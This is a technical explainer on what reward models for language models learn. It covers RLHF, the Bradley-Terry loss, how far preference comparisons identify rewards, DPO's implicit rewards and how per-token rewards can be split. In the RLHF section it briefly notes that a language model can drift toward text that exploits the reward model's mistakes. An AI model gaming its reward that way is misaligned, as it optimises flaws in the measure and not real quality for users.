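# What reward models for language models learn: the structure and identifiability of reward functions

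## What is a reward model and how is it trained?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on records of which of two responses a person, or sometimes an AI judge, preferred. They then use its scores to train a language model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the landmark example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022.

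Each training record contains only a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which response is better, but the trained reward model can score any text. How far the records determine those scores is partly a mathematical question with exact answers, and partly a question about how neural networks generalise.

### Tokens, prompts and prefixes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The user's text is the prompt, written $x$, and the model's answer is the response, written $y$.

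The language model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. It draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

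### From comparisons to a trained language model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have trained on example answers so that it follows instructions reasonably well. A frozen copy of this model later serves as the reference model.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of its last update and advises checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response, which is more accurate,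 longer and more cautious. The record doesn't show which of these qualities influenced the choice.

Annotators often record more than which of two responses they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at once, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. In practice, almost everyone then discards the finer grades and keeps only a chosen response and a rejected one for each pair.

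Next, developers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ to the pairs, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The last step is to train the language model against it. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each complete response once, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Without some restraint the language model can drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and maximise, on average over prompts,

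$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

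A reward model is also useful without this last step. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Lambert's *Lecture 2* calls this the simplest reward-guided method.

### The scalar head

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out notation for the two parts of a language model. The body of the network turns a sequence of tokens into a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The output layer converts $h$ into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

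To build a reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach a linear head in its place. The head is a single row of weights $u$, as long as $h$, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2 + \dots + u_D h_D .$$

The head takes as input $h$ at the last token of the response, by which point the network has processed the whole text. It would also return a number at any earlier token, but the training loss does not use those numbers.

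Training adjusts the head and the body together. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the head has about four thousand weights and the body about seven billion. The body has already learned to represent text before it is trained on comparisons, and this earlier learning matters a good deal for how the model scores responses that no annotator saw.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

The link between scores and verdicts comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and it beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, and gives the form that reward models use:

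$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z = 0$, so two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. This amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, of the loss

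$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If the annotator had picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give a loss of 0.313, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

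Under the formula, a gap of 1 therefore means that the higher-scoring response should win about 73 of every 100 verdicts on that pair. Usually, nobody has collected that many. With only one verdict, the loss for the pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. Other pairs limit this widening because they all share the same weights. Developers also usually make only one pass over the data, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains as a guard against overfitting.

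The formula is an assumption about people, made partly for convenience. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert points out that real preferences can form cycles like this and can change with the framing of the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation for similar reasons. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

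### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a network with a scalar head that outputs a score. It is separate from the language model it helps train.

An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities determine the reward. The reward of a response is $\beta \ln\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which follows from the penalised objective above. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains such a model on the pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate scoring network.

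### Reward models beside automatic checks

A program can often check responses to mathematics and coding problems, and in 2026 developers rely on such checks where they are available. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon with eight training stages. Stages with checkable rewards come early, and RLHF comes last, to improve open-ended quality, because preference rewards are the most vulnerable to gaming. That final stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Researchers also still use scalar reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), for example, uses an open one with eight billion parameters. For its V4 models, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response and grades it, using training data built around written criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash*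 (2026) also describes a generative reward model, but this one compares each response with a fixed reference response. Its developers trained it on preference pairs, with a loss similar to the one above.

### Identifiability

Suppose surveyors can measure only the difference in height between two hilltops. With enough readings, they can establish as precisely as they like that hill A is 40 metres above hill B. But they cannot work out A's height above sea level from any number of these readings, because raising the whole landscape by 500 metres would leave every reading unchanged.

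A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind, under a stated model of how the data arise, determine it uniquely. If readings of a landscape give only differences in height, those differences are identifiable, but the heights are only partially identifiable because adding the same amount to every height leaves the readings unchanged. All the landscapes that fit the readings equally well form an equivalence class. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise data identify only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to both scores is the simplest change that would not affect the data.

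Limited data is a separate problem. After ten noisy readings, the surveyors might estimate that hill A is 43 metres higher than hill B when the true difference is 40. In the standard theory for Bradley-Terry scores, this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. More comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty about sea level. To remove that, the surveyors need something from outside the data, such as a convention (setting hill C's height to zero) or an assumption about the landscape.

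### The rank of a table

One assumption that researchers often bring in from outside concerns the structure of tables. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build every row, where building a row means multiplying each pattern by some number and adding the results. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so one pattern is enough and the rank is 1. If the 9 becomes a 10, the last row is three times (1, 2, 3) plus (0, 0, 1), so the table needs two patterns and its rank is 2. A table of this size can have rank at most 3, which happens when no row is a combination of the other two.

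If we erase the 9 from the original table, the other eight cells determine it when we know that the rank is 1, but any number fits when we know only that the rank is at most 2. The visible cells are the same in both cases, so whether we can recover the missing number depends on what we assume about the rank. Rewards can also go into a table, with one row for each prefix and one column for each possible next token, and most of its cells will be empty.

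Such a table is very large. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Lambert cites a budget of about one million prompts for preference training. The trained model scores every possible text, but its training data only compare pairs of sampled responses, so the data don't directly determine most of the scores.

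## How much of a reward function do comparisons of responses reveal?

We treat each response as a single item with one reward, ignoring for now that it consists of tokens. Suppose also that annotators supply unlimited verdicts and that the Bradley-Terry formula describes them exactly. We then know the exact rate at which one response beats the other in every pair the annotators compare, but these rates only partially identify the rewards.

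### A free constant for every prompt

Adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt $x$ alone to a reward function $r(x,y)$, where $y$ is the response, gives a second reward function, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so $f(x)$ is added to both scores and cancels in the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls two such reward functions equivalent and shows that they imply the same preference rates.

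The converse also holds if annotators compare every pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that imply the same rate for a pair also imply the same gap. Rearranging the equal gaps gives

$$r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2).$$

The left side does not involve $y_2$ and the right side does not involve $y_1$, so both equal a number that depends only on $x$. An equivalence class therefore consists of one reward function and every function we can get from it by adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt, where the constant can differ between prompts.

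Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and its two responses have rewards 3 and 1. Another asks for a poem about rain, and its responses have rewards 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 10 from both rewards for the first prompt gives −7 and −9, which fit the annotators' comparisons equally well. The better answer about Australia now scores far below both poems, though its quality hasn't changed. A developer who pools responses from many prompts and keeps those above a fixed score is therefore relying on a constant for each prompt that the comparisons don't determine. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because all N candidates answer the same prompt.

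A scalar head computes the reward as a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons then identify only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect differences between responses. Prompt length, for instance, is the same for both responses in a pair, so its weight could be anything. A trained network still outputs some reward level for each prompt, which depends partly on the weights that prompts share.

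Developers can also set each prompt's reward level by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted rewards to average zero on every prompt, which makes reinforcement learning less erratic. Answers to a hard question then get the same average score as answers to an easy one, even if their quality differs greatly.

### From preference rates to gaps

Within a prompt, the data are much more informative. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns a preference rate $p$ into a gap:

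$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The reward gaps are $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ between A and B and $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ between B and C. Gaps add up, so A's reward is about 3 above C's, and annotators should prefer A to C about $\sigma(3) \approx 95\%$ of the time, although nobody has compared them. If we set C's reward to 0, then B's is about 2 and A's is about 3.

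This step assumes that the formula holds, which we can test by having annotators compare A and C directly. If they preferred A only 80% of the time, no three scores would fit all three rates.

The inference also becomes fragile when preferences are strong. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which one model learns rates of 0.9999 and 0.02 for two pairs, while another learns 0.9801 and 0.02. Although the models differ by only about two percentage points on one pair, the first implies a rate of 0.995 for a third pair that nobody compared, and the second implies 0.50. This happens because a small change in a rate near 0 or 1 means a large change in the gap. A rate of 0.9801 corresponds to a gap of 3.9, and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. Telling these two rates apart would take a couple of hundred verdicts on a single pair.

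### The unit of reward is a unit of noise

One way to arrive at the Bradley-Terry formula is to imagine that an annotator perceives the reward of each response with some random error, and picks whichever seems higher. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread $s$, the preference rate is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

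The usual formula sets the noise scale $s$ to 1. Multiplying every reward and $s$ by the same positive number leaves all the preference rates unchanged, so comparisons determine reward differences only as multiples of $s$, and can't determine their absolute size unless $s$ is known.

The same holds for the older Thurstone model of 1927, in which the errors follow a normal distribution. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two models side by side. In Thurstone's, the preference rate is

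$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average perceived rewards of the two responses, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the errors (their standard deviations squared), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both errors have standard deviation 1, a rate of 0.73 means a gap of 0.87. If both have standard deviation 2, it means a gap of 1.73. The shape of the noise matters a little too. With equal noise for all three responses, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 96% of the time, where Bradley-Terry predicts 95%.

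Noise may also differ between prompts. A fitted gap measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, so if annotators are consistent about facts and erratic about poems, a gap of 1 reflects a larger difference in quality between two poems than between two factual answers. For the same reason, a spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that many annotators miss.

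### Perfect annotators reveal less

Now suppose that annotators always choose the response with the higher reward, and that they choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C would produce these choices, but so would 10, 2 and 0. The comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards for responses to the same prompt.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than error-free ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make more mistakes when two rewards are close, so the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. It adds that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If an annotator chooses the wrong response one time in ten for every pair, the higher-reward response wins 90% of the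 time whatever the gap, and the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

A correct ranking of responses is enough for best-of-N sampling, where the top response stays the same under any order-preserving change to the rewards, but it is not enough for training a language model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that later optimisation needs only a reward model that ranks responses correctly. But a language model samples its responses, so training has to weigh the chance of a good response against the chance of a bad one. Suppose one model always writes B and another writes A or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the first model averages 2 and the second 1.5. If the rewards are 10, 2 and 0, the order is the same, but the second model averages 5 while the first still averages 2.

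### Matching a data source to a use

Whether an ambiguity matters thus depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues built a general framework around this idea.

A function $F$ can represent a data source by taking a reward function $R$ and returning the unlimited data the source would generate, such as a complete table of preference rates. Two reward functions belong to the same class if $F(R_1) = F(R_2)$. A learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly could learn any member of the true reward function's class.

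They represent a use of the reward in the same way, as a function $G$. For example, $G(R)$ might be the best response to each prompt. This also divides reward functions into classes, and swapping one member of a class for another does no harm to that use. The data source is sufficient when

$$F(R_1) = F(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; G(R_1) = G(R_2),$$

which means that every class of the data source lies inside a single class of the use. Bradley-Terry data are sufficient for finding the best response to each prompt, since adding a constant to a prompt never changes which response comes first. They are not sufficient for deciding which of two prompts received the better answer.

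The paper's results concern an agent that moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. The total reward of a complete path, with later steps discounted, corresponds to a response's reward. The data may also be insufficient to determine how the total divides among the steps, and the same question arises for how a response's reward divides among its tokens.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete paths determine the paths' total rewards up to a single additive constant. All paths share this constant because the annotators may compare paths that start in different places. Preference data for language models lack comparisons between responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own constant. If annotators can also compare fragments of paths, including an empty fragment whose total is zero by definition, the comparisons determine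 the totals exactly.

How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about a reward function depends on the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the results. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments this is the only change that leaves the results the same, while in others any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero also does so. Comparisons can reveal something about the size of rewards because a fragment's reward is the sum of its step rewards. If two small steps together outrank one large step, the large step's reward must be less than the sum of the other two. Whole responses treated as single items do not have this additive structure. For noiseless comparisons of complete paths, Skalse and colleagues prove only that certain changes, including positive rescaling, go undetected, and they leave open whether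 there are others.

They also consider choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over paths. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. If the annotator judges by average reward, B's reward must be two thirds of the way from C's to A's, as it is with rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Lotteries therefore reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards even when the annotator's choices have no noise. Adding a constant to every path's total reward or multiplying all the totals by a positive number still leaves the choices unchanged, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed for utilities in the 1940s.

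The table below shows what these ideas imply for the responses to one prompt. The last column refers to the penalised objective of RLHF with a given $\beta$.

| Unlimited data | Undetectable changes | Find the best response | Rank language models by average reward | Solve the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons, known noise level | Adding a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
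| Bradley-Terry comparisons, unknown noise level | Adding a constant, positive rescaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices between lotteries | Adding a constant, positive rescaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noiseless comparisons | Any order-preserving change | Yes | No | No |

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either alone when each gives some information that the other doesn't. Comparisons, for example, give only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding an absolute rating of one response per prompt, which gives no differences by itself, would determine the reward of every response. All these results assume unlimited data from people whose choices exactly follow the assumed model, and the paper acknowledges that real annotators' choices probably don't.

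### How DPO picks one reward from each class

Adding a constant $f(x)$ to the rewards for a prompt changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the language model writes. The penalised objective therefore has the same solution for every reward function in an equivalence class, a fact that DPO uses.

The derivation starts by solving the objective for one prompt. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

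This is the reference model with extra weight on responses that have high rewards, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the unique solution is $\pi = \pi_r$. Taking the logarithm of the definition of $\pi_r$ then expresses the reward through the probabilities:

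$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Putting the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi_r$ turns the Bradley-Terry loss into the DPO loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

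The implicit reward is the original reward minus $\beta \ln Z(x)$, so it belongs to the same class. It is the only member of that class for which $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every class has a member of this form, so writing the reward as a log-ratio does not exclude any class.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small case with $\beta = 0.5$. The two "prompts" are an engine with low mileage and one with high mileage, and the two "responses" are to keep the engine or replace it.

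| Mileage | Action | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.968 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.032 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.730 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.270 | −0.399 |

The gap between keeping and replacing the engine is the same in the original and implicit rewards, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high mileage. But the implicit rewards are 0.761 lower than the original ones at low mileage and 0.101 higher at high mileage. As a result, keeping the engine has a much higher original reward at low mileage than at high mileage, but a lower implicit reward. An implicit reward is therefore no better suited than any other to comparisons across prompts.

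### Which responses do the comparisons link?

The comparison graph has a dot for each possible response to a prompt and a line between any two that annotators have compared. So far, these lines have connected all the responses. If a chain of lines joins two responses, the reward gaps along the chain add up to the gap between them, as they did for A, B and C. But if annotators have compared only A with B and C with D, we can raise the rewards of both C and D by 50 without changing the preference rate for either pair. Each separate piece of the graph has its own free constant, and a response that nobody has compared is a piece by itself.

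With a limited number of verdicts, there is a further requirement, because the best-fitting gap between two scores can be infinite. If A wins seven of ten verdicts against B, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, but if A wins all ten, it is infinite, as it is for a pair with a single verdict. The mathematician L. R. Ford gave the general condition in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique up to a constant, if every way of splitting the responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. A single ranking of several responses, like those collected for InstructGPT, links all the responses but doesn't meet this condition, because the top response never loses and so nothing in the ranking limits how high its score can go.

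Typical datasets provide even less information per prompt. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one pair of responses with one label. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, labeled by GPT-4, but a widely used version keeps only two of them. When a prompt has only two responses, its comparison graph has a single line, and the label shows only which response was preferred.

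Training nevertheless produces finite gaps, partly because the same weights score every pair and developers usually stop after one pass through the data. The loss gradient that widens a gap also shrinks as the gap grows. Its magnitude is $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5. With one verdict per pair, the size of a fitted gap depends on the details of training and doesn't directly measure how often people would prefer one response to the other.

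### Does DPO have a unique best fit?

Comparisons don't determine the score of a response that nobody compared. In an explicit reward model, this affects only that score. In DPO, the reward comes from the language model's own probabilities, so it affects what the model writes. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to DPO for this reason in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, later published at ICML 2025. They prove that when some response appears in no comparison, the DPO loss has either no best fit or more than one.

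An example with three responses shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $\beta = 1$, and annotators compare only A and B, where A's true reward is 1 higher than B's. Any language model with $\pi(A)/\pi(B) = (0.5/0.3) \times e \approx 4.53$ is then a best fit. Probabilities of 0.655, 0.145 and 0.2 satisfy this, and so do 0.082, 0.018 and 0.9, although the second model writes C, which nobody judged, 90% of the time. Both have the same loss, but at most one of the best fits can solve the penalised objective for the true rewards, which is what DPO is meant to do.

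*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same freedom for a single pair. The loss constrains the probabilities of the two responses with only one equation, which leaves a line of equally good solutions along which both probabilities can shrink towards zero. Several groups have observed this kind of decline during DPO training, with even the chosen response becoming less likely. The freedom allows the decline but doesn't explain why training moves in that direction. Researchers have proposed several explanations based on the details of the updates.

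Hong and colleagues propose replacing Bradley-Terry with an energy-based model, in which the probability that a response is preferred to all others is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Because this model involves every possible response at once, its best fit is unique. The proof assumes that only finitely many responses could be preferred to all others, and that the rewards of the rest tend to minus infinity.

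No dataset contains judgments of all possible responses, so in practice the method uses an approximation. Its loss compares the chosen response with the rejected one and also with responses to other prompts, which it treats as certain to lose. Without those mismatched responses, the loss reduces to the DPO loss. The extra information therefore comes from an added assumption, which is sensible because an answer to a different question is almost always worse.

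They tested it on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, the new method's length-adjusted win rate was 19.2%, against 17.4% for DPO. Using all four responses per prompt raised it to 22.0%. But DPO with a constant margin added to the rejected response's reward reached 22.3% using only pairs, and the new method with the same margin reached 23.0%. The mismatched responses seem to give a small but real benefit in this test. A preliminary check is more informative. It found that DPO's implicit rewards for mismatched responses were not substantially below those for rejected ones, although hardly anyone would prefer an answer to a different question.

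There seems to be no direct reply to Hong and colleagues, but two other papers help show when the problem arises. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum over a fixed set of $K$ responses if their scores must sum to zero. This is consistent with the objection, which concerns a response that no pair includes, because a unique optimum requires the sampled pairs to link all $K$ responses.

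Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss, in the limit of unlimited data, into two parts. One part raises the probability of responses that tend to win and lowers that of responses that tend to lose. The other keeps the language model near the reference model and doesn't depend on which responses won. Standard DPO estimates both parts from the labelled pairs alone, and they argue that this is why it leaves the probabilities of responses partly undetermined. If the second part covers all possible responses, any optimum gives every unjudged response the same ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Responses that won more than they lost have a higher ratio, and those that lost more have a lower one.

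In the example with three responses, this rules out moving probability freely between C and the other two by treating an unjudged response like one that won and lost equally often. That is again an assumption, not something annotators reported. The full second part also requires too much computation, and an optimum may not exist on limited data. The practical version combines all unjudged responses into one artificial response, and it has an optimum if developers choose its main setting well. In the paper's experiments, it performed about as well as DPO or better and reduced the unwanted fall in probabilities.

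## Can comparisons of whole responses reveal the reward of each token?

A language model receives one reward for a whole response but writes the response one token at a time. If developers knew how much each token contributed to the reward, they could reinforce only the choices that made the response better. Even unlimited comparisons of whole responses don't reveal these contributions, because they constrain only the sum of the token rewards, and many different sets of token rewards have the same sum.

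### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe text generation in this way. The state is the prefix $s$, the action is the next token $a$, and the new state is the longer prefix $sa$. The process begins at the prompt $x$ and stops when the response is complete. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for writing token $a$ after prefix $s$, the reward of a response of $T$ tokens is

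$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_1 = x .$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then depends only on the difference between two such sums. Standard RLHF, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is the special case in which the last token gets the reward model's whole score and every earlier token gets zero.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and every response to a certain prompt is two tokens long. The responses AA, AB, BA and BB have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The table gives three ways to split these totals between the tokens.

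| Split | A first | B first | A after A | B after A | A or B after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.61 | −1.82 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0 |

The average split gives the first token the average total of the responses that begin with it, which is 3 for A and 1 for B, and gives the second token the remainder. The DPO split uses the log-ratios $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the language model that solves the penalised objective, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that always gives each token a probability of one half. Its totals are all 2.82 lower than the original ones, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot detect such a constant shift.

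All three splits give AA a total 3 higher than BA, so they all imply that annotators prefer AA 95% of the time. But they disagree about the first token, where A is worth 0, 2 or 2.43 more than B. Another split could even make A worth less than B. For example, we could give a first A −10 and a first B +10. If a second token then got 14 (for A) or 12 (for B) after a first A, and −9 after a first B, every response would keep its total.

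### One free number for every unfinished prefix

All these reassignments are examples of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It uses any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, called a potential, and changes the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(sa) - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the rewards of a response, the intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the potentials at the prompt and the complete response remain. If $\Phi$ is zero at every complete response, the total changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt $x$. For instance, setting $\Phi$ to 3 at the prefix A, 1 at the prefix B and 0 at the prompt turns the last-token split into the average split.

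Conversely, any change to the token rewards that comparisons of complete responses can't detect is a potential shaping. Suppose that $r$ and $r'$ give totals that differ by the same constant $c$ for every response to a prompt, and let $d = r' - r$. There is only one way to reach a prefix $s$ from the prompt, which is to write its tokens in order. We can therefore define $D(s)$ as the sum of $d$ over those tokens. Writing one more token gives $D(sa) = D(s) + d(s,a)$, so

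$$d(s,a) = D(sa) - D(s).$$

$D$ equals $c$ at every complete response, so $\Phi = D - c$ is zero there. $\Phi$ also has the same differences as $D$, so $r'$ is a potential shaping of $r$.

The proof also shows that comparisons leave one free number for every unfinished prefix, including the prompt. The example has six token rewards, and knowing the four totals would leave two free numbers, one for the prefix A and one for the prefix B. Comparisons leave a third because they determine the totals only up to a constant for the prompt.

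Comparisons of whole responses do determine some facts about token rewards. Two continuations of the same prefix share the prefix's reward, so the difference between their remaining rewards is the same in every split. For example, after a first A, a second A is worth 2 more than a second B in every row of the table. This is a difference between single tokens only because these tokens end the response. Earlier in a response, the data determine only differences between whole continuations.

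Skalse and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for general decision processes, including those where several routes lead to the same state. Comparisons of complete paths determine the step rewards up to potential shaping, where the potential has the same value at every starting state. They do not determine the rewards of steps that no path can reach. For language models, the potential's starting value can differ from prompt to prompt, as can the constant added to the rewards of whole responses.

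### What would comparisons of fragments add?

A fragment is a run of consecutive tokens together with the prefix it follows. Suppose annotators compare fragments of every length, including the empty one, and judge each by the sum of the rewards inside it. Skalse and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry comparisons determine these sums exactly. Since a single token is a fragment, its reward can be calculated from how often annotators prefer it to the empty fragment. In the example, they would prefer a first A to the empty fragment 50% of the time if the last-token split were the true one, 95% if the average split were, and 65% if the DPO split were.

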